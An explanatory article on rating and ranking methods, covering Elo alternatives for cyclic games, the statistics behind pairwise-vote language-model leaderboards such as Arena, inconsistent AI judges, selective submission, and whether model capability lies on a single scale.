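Lanctot and colleagues also compared voting rules with Elo on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven people make and break alliances. They ranked players using most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the rest. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by their head-to-head records, did best, significantly better than Elo. The Borda count did significantly worse than Elo. The 52,958 players averaged only about four games each, so Copeland's result suggests that a method with no formula for win probabilities can sometimes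 order players better than Elo when data are scarce.

Voting rules don't estimate the chance of winning a particular game, and they ignore margins within a task. A program that beats another by one point on a task gets the same vote as one that doubles the other's score. Some rules are also impractical when there are many players. Maximal lotteries for the Diplomacy players would require a table with about 2.8 billion entries.

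### Ratings that keep the order of a transitive game

Elo can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle, because lopsided wins affect the totals more than narrow ones. Vadori and Savani correct this by making wins more equal in size before fitting the ratings. They write each result as a margin x between −1 and 1 (twice the win rate, minus 1) and replace it with tanh(βx)/β, where tanh flattens large values. A larger β brings all wins closer to the same size. They call this method hyperbolic Elo.

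In the three-player game above, a 55% win rate is a margin of 0.1 and a 95% win rate is a margin of 0.9, nine times as large. With β at 5, these margins become 0.092 and 0.200. The adjusted margins add up to 0.185 for player 1 and 0.108 for player 2, so player 1 now has the higher rating.

Vadori and Savani proved that this always gives the correct order when there are no cycles or exact ties and β is large enough. It follows that a game without ties is transitive exactly when one number per player is enough to identify the favourite in every pairing. These numbers show who is better but not by how much, and game theorists call them an ordinal potential.

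For games with cycles, Vadori and Savani train a neural network to find the ordinal ratings, the cyclic part and the formulas that convert both into win rates. Players in the same cycle should get the same rating. Among 20 agents from AlphaStar's training, the top seven had separate ratings, the next 12 shared one rating because they formed a large cycle, and one was last.

The next table shows how often each method identified the favourite. All except Elo used three pairs of cyclic numbers per player.

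| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Sum of disc games | Ordinal-potential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 93% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| AlphaStar agents | 86% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Go, 4-by-4 board | 84% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Blotto | 77% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

Most of the improvement over Elo comes from allowing for cycles at all. The neural network adds a few percentage points and takes longer to compute. Counting a 51% win rate nearly as much as a 99% one also increases the effect of luck, so the method needs enough games to identify the favourite in every close pairing. Updating hyperbolic Elo after each game would also require keeping a record for every pair of players, which ordinary Elo doesn't require.

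### Comparing the methods

These methods serve different purposes, so none is always the best replacement for Elo. Ordinary Elo is still hard to improve on for forecasting games between people with short records. The methods with extra numbers are more useful when a developer can have every pair of programs play thousands of games. If someone might enter many copies of the same program, clone-proof voting rules are safer than Nash averaging, because they use all the tasks and their rankings were more stable in the Atari tests.

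| Method | Does it give one ranking? | Effect of clones | Predicts each pairing? | Stability | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Yes | Shift ratings | Yes, but not cycles | Changes gradually | Few games per player |
| Multidimensional Elo | Yes, but the order can be wrong | Shift ratings | Yes | Changes gradually | Many games per player |
| Disc rating | Only if the main disc game is transitive | Can shift the fit | Yes | Ranking can disappear | Many games per player |
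| Intransitive Bradley–Terry | Yes, in blocks if evidence is weak | Shift ratings | Yes, with uncertainty | Pulls weak effects towards zero | Many games per pair to detect cycles |
| Close and Sort | Yes | Can change the order | Only through the fitted disc game | Close pairings can change the order | Every pair |
| Nash averaging | Yes, with ties at the top | None | No | Can jump | Every pair, or every program on every task |
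| Alpha-Rank | Yes, but most shares may be zero | Shift shares | No | Can jump when α is large | Every pair or combination |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | None on the order of the others | No | Close votes can change the order | Rankings from tasks or games |
| Ordinal-potential ratings | Yes, with ties within cycles | None on the order if there are no cycles | Yes, in the full version | Close pairings can create or remove ties | Enough games to identify each favourite |

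## Language-model leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Public leaderboards for language models apply Elo-style ratings to people's votes. The largest is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. A user types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models, then votes for one, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. On such a leaderboard, one model "beats" another if most of the people who choose between them prefer its answers.

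### How Arena calculates its scores

Arena has used the Bradley–Terry model since December 2023, according to University of Michigan (2025). Its scores are Elo ratings fitted to all the votes at once. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses votes released in July 2025 and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1,061. The 63-point gap implies that voters would prefer Pro to Flash 59% of the time.

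The site shows new and leading models more often, so some pairs meet more often than others. The calculation corrects for this by giving votes on common pairs less weight. If one pair is four times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describe the resulting scores as unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. But if the log-odds aren't additive, the scores are correct only as a summary of results on a schedule where every pair meets equally often, and no weighting can supply results for pairs that never met.

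Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the July 2025 example, Grok 4 ranks third, but its range among the top ten is second to eighth. These ranges account for luck in the votes, but not for a poor fit between the votes and the formula.

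Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer or has more formatting. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced a correction for each answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. With the correction, the log-odds of a vote equal the difference between the models' scores plus a weighted term for each difference in style, with the weights estimated from the votes. When Arena first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

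In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from the same company. Arena added a term for each bias. Each model still has only one score, so the leaderboard can't represent a cycle.

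### Why consistent voters can produce cycles

Votes can form a cycle even if every voter ranks the models consistently. Suppose three equally large groups of users want different things from a model:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Novelists | B | C | A |
| Students | C | A | B |

Programmers and students prefer A to B, programmers and novelists prefer B to C, and novelists and students prefer C to A. If the three groups cast equal numbers of votes, each model beats the next with two thirds of the votes. The fitted scores would all be equal, as in rock-paper-scissors, however many people voted. A single person who used the models for all three purposes could produce the same cycle.

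Benchmarks can produce cycles in the same way if each measure of performance counts as a voter. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this idea to results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using six measures that include accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 subjects, at least one group of three models formed a cycle on at least one set of three measures. This could easily happen by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the six measures and many ways to choose three models. If three measures ranked models at random, about 1 in 18 groups of three models would form a cycle.

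A single ranking can also serve voters badly when there is no cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking. In both, every model beats each model later in the alphabet with 60% of the votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both populations the same scores.

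Suppose each user tries the top three models, A, B and C. In the first population, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, while in the second, every user finds their favourite. A method that uses only the vote totals for each pair cannot distinguish the two populations. Haghtalab and colleagues propose asking each user for several comparisons and choosing the top models so that every large group has one it likes.

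Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) that Arena's users disagree mainly by language. Using about 89,000 votes on 52 models, they ranked the models separately for different groups of votes. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. The models' scores were much more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes, which suggests that people in the same language group agree more with one another.

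Moondra and colleagues also found that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This would happen if voters preferred the better model 64% of the time, so it need not mean severe disagreement. They also measured how well each ranking predicted the same votes used to fit it, which favours rankings for small groups because these can fit chance variation in their own votes. The study is therefore better evidence that languages differ than that the overall ranking is useless.

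### How cyclic real votes are

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures the cyclic part of an older set of 57,477 Arena votes. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic share of the log-odds is 4.2%. Votes simulated from the fitted scores, with no real cyclic part, have an average share of 2.5%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

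The votes therefore don't fit one score per model exactly, but the misfit is small. The share is far below the 61% that Okahara and colleagues estimated for baseball, partly because language models differ more in strength than baseball teams do. No individual cycle is distinguishable from chance. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, weakens the evidence of a misfit (p = 0.06).

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to leads of 105 and 73 Elo points.

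They estimated how much the log-odds between related models exceed the usual prediction, and repeated the analysis on a smaller set of newer models:

| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% to 76%. One possible explanation is that a choice between very different answers depends partly on taste, which makes the result less predictable. Near-copies share most of their style, so voters decide on the few points where one answer is better. Related models also tie more often, but when voters choose, they agree more.

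This breaks additivity without creating a cycle. Multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never changes the favourite, so the scores can still rank every pair correctly. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for family relationships changed models' scores by an average of 2.2 points, and none by more than 8. They also tested a method that gives each model several numbers and allows cycles. It reduced the average logarithmic error on held-out votes, about 1.05, by at most 0.0002, and it did worse than ordinary scores on held-out pairs of models.

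One score per model therefore ranks the models in these votes well, but it is less reliable for comparing a new version of a model with the old one. A developer who needs that comparison can collect direct votes between the two versions. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

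These results cover votes pooled over all users and prompts. Cycles within one group could cancel against opposite cycles in another, as they can when chess players share a rating bin. Failing to find a strong cycle also doesn't prove that there is none, and Toyoda's test for transitivity can't resolve the question because Arena's pairs have unequal numbers of votes.

### Inconsistent AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge, because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a judge's preferences form cycles on a single prompt, where the cause can't be a mixture of prompts. The tests use AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model.

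Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four results. They tested two judges on groups of three models, some far apart in strength and some close together. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle.

| Strength gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
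|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than a judge that tossed a coin for each pair, which would form cycles on 25% of prompts. Changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it formed some cycles even on prompts where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of answer order but produced more cycles.

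An AI judge may also behave like a group of voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model that uses one consistent ranking on some occasions and a different one on others. Its combined choices can form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one, so a judge that looks inconsistent may be switching between several consistent sets of priorities.

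The cycles on individual prompts largely averaged out. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three. The win rates were still not additive. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

Small departures like this were enough to make the ranking depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better model does at least as well against every opponent, so every baseline would have given the same order, apart from ties. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since models with nearly equal win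 rates can easily swap places.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena's by counting how many of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order:

| Method | No correction for length | Correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 35 pairs | 17 pairs |
| Every model against every other | 30 pairs | 13 pairs |

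The round-robin helped, but correcting for judges' preference for long answers helped considerably more. The round-robin averages each model's results over all its opponents, so no single baseline can decide the order, but it does not remove cycles. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes 19 comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced this to about five by matching the new model with opponents of similar strength, and the ranking was almost as accurate.

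Both judges are now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current judges. Liu and colleagues tested *Close and Sort* on verdicts by ten AI judges. In those verdicts, the share of comparisons with a cycle was 29.5% among the seven strongest models, 40% in the sixth of nine groups ordered by strength, and about 34% on average in the three weakest groups. This pattern resembles a spinning top, but chance probably explains most of the cycles, and chance produces fewer cycles in groups whose models are further apart in strength.

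### Repeated prompts and equilibrium ratings

The mix of prompts can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. If the two kinds are equally common, A wins 55% of votes and leads by 35 Elo points. If three quarters are writing prompts, A wins 47.5% and B leads by 17.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when developers try to maximise such a rating. The simulated models specialised in the skills that occurred most often in the prompts. Adding the prompts that, on average, best separated the models made the specialisation worse, because these prompts tested the same skills.

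Their alternative extends Nash averaging to a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, the "king" chooses a model, and the "rebel" chooses a model to oppose it:

1. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a score from −1 to 1.
2. The rebel gets the opposite score, or −1 for choosing the same model as the king.
3. The prompt player scores more when the judge has a stronger preference either way, and so benefits from prompts that separate the two models.

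At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is the amount the king player would gain or lose by switching to it at the equilibrium, so the best models get zero and the others get negative ratings.

A game like this can have many equilibria, and people commonly choose the one closest to an even mixture. But if there are nine copies of one prompt and one copy of another, an even mixture gives the first prompt 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues use a measure of evenness that treats exact copies as a single choice, so each prompt gets half. The same method removes the effect of copied models.

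They tested this on 500 prompts and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of models eight times on every prompt, for a total of 544,000 judgments. On the original prompts, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in both. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500.

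The experiment shows that repetition has little effect on the equilibrium ratings, but it does not show that their order is correct. The judge was also the top-ranked model, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The ratings also depend mostly on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, as they did on a few games in the Atari re-evaluation.

Ignoring repetition can also be undesirable. A thousand copies of a coding question may be an attempt to manipulate the ranking, or a thousand people may want help with the same problem. In an election, each of those people would expect their vote to count. Equilibrium ratings are therefore better suited to finding models without serious weaknesses than to finding the model most users would prefer.

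### Selective submission and small samples

Some disputes about leaderboards would arise even if there were no cycles and the log-odds added up perfectly. In the best known, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Chatbot Arena for letting some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. It found that one company had tested 27 versions this way. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points, enough for a weaker family of models to overtake a stronger one.

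In its reply, Arena accepted some of the recommendations but said that this selection bias disappears quickly. It also argued that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Luck alone would have a smaller effect. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, a typical score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the luckiest of 20 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Luck could add 50 points only if each version had fewer than 200 votes. With larger samples, most of a 50-point gain must therefore come from real differences between the versions.

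Under its April 2026 rules, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. The new votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but developers still benefit from being able to test many versions and keep the one that Arena's users like best, which may not be the best for other users.

According to The Decoder, the critics wanted Arena to keep all tested versions visible, limit how many each company can submit, and clearly record which models it removes. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but it still shares results for unreleased versions privately, and the rules set no fixed limit on the number of these versions.

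Rankings can also be unreliable when scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would rarely matter. Still, the leading scores were so close that first place meant little. In such cases, the range of possible ranks is a better guide.

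Companies can also affect a ranking by choosing which models to enter, since a model's fitted score depends on which other models are entered. In an experiment in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), strategic entries could raise a model by up to 15 places under the ordinary Borda count. Changing how many points each place in a voter's ranking is worth reduced the maximum to 8. Adapting this method to Bradley–Terry scores involves dividing the voters into groups, and the rankings become less stable as the groups get smaller.

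## Whether capability lies on one scale

A leaderboard gives each language model one score, which people often read as a measure of its general capability. Critics of this reading make three different claims: that head-to-head results contain cycles, that ability has several independent components (such as skill at maths and writing), and, most sweepingly, that no overall ranking of models means anything. Each claim needs its own evidence, because neither of the first two implies the other, and an overall ranking can still be useful if either is true.

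### Cycles and separate abilities

Suppose three models take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| | Coding | Maths | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73 |
| **B** | 85 | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| **C** | 40 | 80 | 70 | 63 |

A comes first, second and third on the three tests, B comes second, third and first, and C comes third, first and second. No model is best on every test, but their average scores still rank them B, A, C. If maths counted for three quarters of the total and the other tests for an eighth each, the order would be C, A, B. Different weights can change the ranking, but no fixed weights can produce a cycle, as with the weighted chess skills earlier.

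Now suppose the better model is the one that wins more tests. A beats B on coding and maths, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on maths and writing, so the three form a cycle. This rule gives C's 50-point deficit to A on coding the same weight as its 10-point lead on maths.

Results can form a cycle even when one number describes each player completely. In a strategy game, for example, players might differ only in how long they build up their economy before attacking. A player who attacks after three minutes beats one who waits nine minutes and has no early defence. The nine-minute player beats a six-minute player by surviving the attack and then having more resources. The six-minute player has just enough defence to beat the three-minute player, which completes the cycle.

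An overall ranking can still be meaningful when there are cycles or separate abilities. For example, a fourth model that scored 30 on every test would come last however the tests were weighted, and would also lose to each of the others by tests won. The order of two models is open to dispute only when each is better than the other at something. How informative an overall ranking is therefore depends on how many pairs of models are like this, which has to be measured.

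### Three games, three rankings

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that data from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other. The tested models were among the best available in February 2026, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far as text, and a model that gave four illegal moves in a row lost. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every series of deals twice and swapped cards the second time. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves who eliminate the others one by one, while the rest try to identify them and vote them out.

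The table gives each model's score and rank. Poker scores are in big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Werewolf scores come from a version of the equilibrium ratings of Liu, Gemp and colleagues in which game roles replace prompts.

| Model | Chess, Elo points | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf, equilibrium rating |
|---|---|---|---|
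| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1st) | −15 (8th) | 0.10% (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (2nd) | +5 (6th) | −0.36% (2nd) |
| o3 | 1009 (3rd) | +30 (2nd) | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (4th) | +47 (1st) | −1.12% (3rd) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (5th) | +27 (3rd) | −5.28% (7th) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (6th) | −19 (9th) | −5.23% (6th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (7th) | −95 (10th) | −6.78% (8th) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (8th) | +18 (4th) | −1.31% (4th) |
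| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (9th) | +13 (5th) | −3.67% (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (10th) | did not play | did not play |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 (11th) | −10 (7th) | did not play |

Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 finished fourth in chess but won at poker. Luck can't explain the reversal, because the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap in either game. In chess, the bottom of Gemini 3 Pro's interval is about 200 rating points above the top of GPT-5.2's. In poker, GPT-5.2's interval runs from 40 to 54, and Gemini 3 Pro's runs from −19 to −11.

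Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.16 between chess and poker. With ten models or fewer, these figures are very uncertain. The true correlation between chess and poker could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

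Each game also tests more than one skill. The weakest chess models often needed more than five extra attempts per game to produce legal moves, so their ratings partly reflect how well they keep track of the board. In poker, when its opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time, the highest rate of any model, and re-raised only 6% of the time, the lowest. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this passive play contributed substantially to its losses. Folding too often is a weakness at poker, but it isn't much evidence of poor reasoning in general.

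### Does poker contain a cycle?

GPT-5 mini lost far more money at poker than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. A match win rate measures how often a model finishes ahead, not by how much. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, so it may have won many small pots from opponents that folded too readily. Grok 4, by contrast, had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third by winnings because it won large amounts from the weaker ones.

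These upsets alone don't form a cycle. GPT-5 mini beat the two Gemini models and lost to the other seven, so a cycle through GPT-5 mini would require a Gemini model to have beaten one of those seven. The beaten model could not be GPT-5.2, which beat every other model, or o3, which lost only to GPT-5.2.

If there were no cycles or ties involving GPT-5 mini, both Gemini models must have lost to all eight of the others. Grok 4's three winning records would then be against GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models. Losing to all eight would be surprising for Gemini 3 Flash, which made a small profit overall, but a model that folds often can lose many matches narrowly and win a few by a lot. The pairings that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues discuss are consistent with either possibility. They show that winnings and match wins rank the models differently, but they don't show a cycle.

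The Werewolf results contained no cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each model finished a game with a higher score than each of the others, and the totals put all eight models in a single order. Elo, two voting rules and the equilibrium ratings all gave the same order. Random samples of 1,000 games from the data averaged about two cycles each. Samples as large as the full dataset averaged 0.05, so most of the cycles in the small samples were probably due to chance.

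Models can have different strengths and weaknesses in Werewolf and still form a clear ranking, so the absence of cycles doesn't mean that the game tests only one ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, did badly as the seer, a player who secretly learns others' roles and has to use the information without attracting suspicion.

### Combining the three games

Eight models played all three games, giving 28 pairs. In 12 of the pairs, one model ranked above the other in every game. If the three rankings were unrelated, we would expect about seven such pairs. GPT-5.2 ranked above five of the other models in all three games, so it stays ahead of those five whatever weight each game gets. In the other 16 pairs, the order depends on the weights.

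Comparing each pair of models by which one ranks higher in more of the three games produces no cycle, unlike in the three-test example. The order is Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. Averaging each model's ranks moves GPT-5.2 from third to first and leaves the others in the same order. An overall ranking is therefore fairly informative about which models belong in the top three, but choosing the best of those three requires deciding how much poker matters. Three games are also a small sample, and other games might produce a quite different ranking.

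Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the games test distinct kinds of strategic skill, and they report a separate score for each. They also plan to develop a combined rating.

### How closely benchmark scores agree

Scores on ordinary benchmarks agree much more closely than the chess and poker results do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model that beats another at coding will usually beat it at maths too.

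Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many hidden quantities, or factors, could account for such correlations. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of scores, or component, that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If ten tests were unrelated, each component would explain about a tenth of the variation, whereas a single component would explain all of it if one ability determined every score.

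*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with this factor, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance in each. An earlier analysis, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance.

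A general factor also appears in tests of creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. In random tables of the same size, the largest factor rarely explained more than about 26%. Leaving out one of the six domains hardly changed the result.

Epoch AI uses this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so that a model gets a higher score for doing well on benchmarks where capable models score low. The approach comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. In its simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, which is the Elo formula with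 questions as the opponents.

The index can therefore compare models that have no benchmarks in common, just as Elo can compare players who have never met. Both methods assume that ability lies on a single scale. If one model is unusually good at coding and another at maths, their ranking may depend on which benchmarks each was tested on. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and maths, which are more useful to someone who cares about only one of them.

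### What the remaining components capture

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general component. In the data behind the index, this component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and only barely.

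That component was high for models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but weak at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all made by OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. A single capability score leaves out this difference in strengths, although the component explains much less of the variance than the general one.

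Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so many scores in the analysis were missing. Epoch AI estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models. This can hide unusual strengths and weaknesses, because a model that differs from those five on a missing benchmark gets an estimate that makes it look like them.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the three abilities were distinct but not independent. A general factor could produce correlations like these. The sample was also smaller than the 100 models that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats as the minimum for a valid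 factor analysis. A larger sample can also contain less information than its size suggests if many of the models are versions of one another.

Creativity might be a second general dimension. *AGC-Bench* removed the part of each score that a test of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could predict, and one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance. But this percentage doesn't measure how much variance remained. An imperfect reasoning test would also leave some general ability in the scores, which could produce a common factor by itself.

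### Choosing the tests

How much variance a general factor explains depends on which tests researchers include. Ten tests of the same skill would produce one very large factor, whatever other skills the models had. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct abilities. Adding poker to a set of maths and coding benchmarks would probably lower the figure.

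The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organisation began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months, and seven of the latest 13 are also used in the index. New benchmarks are needed because models eventually get nearly everything right on the old ones. But adding them can change a model's position on the scale even though the model hasn't changed, just as a human's position changed when Balduzzi and colleagues reweighted the Atari games.

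Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the models come from a wide range of dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Current models can still have different strengths on benchmarks that are highly correlated overall.

Extending the three-test example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose developers release four generations of models, three in each, and each generation scores 10 points higher on every test than the one before. Within a generation, the models have the same ranks as A, B and C, and on each test the best scores 4 points above the generation's average and the worst 4 points below. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.88, and one component explains 92% of the variance, a larger share than in any of the studies above. Yet the three models in each generation still form a cycle when compared by number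 of tests won. Within a single generation, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5.

A general factor can therefore be excellent for comparing today's models with those of two years ago and still be no help to a customer choosing among today's best three.

### Shared training

Scores can also rise together without a shared ability behind them. A well-funded school may get better results than a poor one in both music and maths, even if learning music does nothing for a pupil's maths. Similarly, a developer with more money and computing power can improve a model at many unrelated tasks. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of a model's size.

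Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, and raising it improves all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want them to and developers do the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The evidence is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent view. But early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

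The difference matters most for tasks that developers haven't trained for. In a deep world, a model with a high general score should do well on them. In a contingent world, the score mainly reflects how much developers have invested in tasks similar to the benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

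### Weaknesses that correlations miss

Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that a capable model has no serious weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro would probably score very well on an index that included chess and Werewolf, but a user couldn't tell from that score that it is weak at poker.

Weaknesses that all models share are even harder to find. Factor analysis explains differences between models, so a task that every model fails equally badly adds nothing to any factor. For example, several Go programs stronger than any human shared KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones, and comparing their results in ordinary games would not have revealed it.

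### The debate over *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*

Yudkowsky (2025) argues for a general scale in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story on the online forum LessWrong. A chess club player named Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master. Another character, Tessa, notes that this would require a rating of about 2330. Humman, who goes on to lose badly, replies that one number can't summarise a player's style. He says some players are better at one tactic and some at another, so nobody in the "top tier", where he places himself, is truly better than anyone else there.

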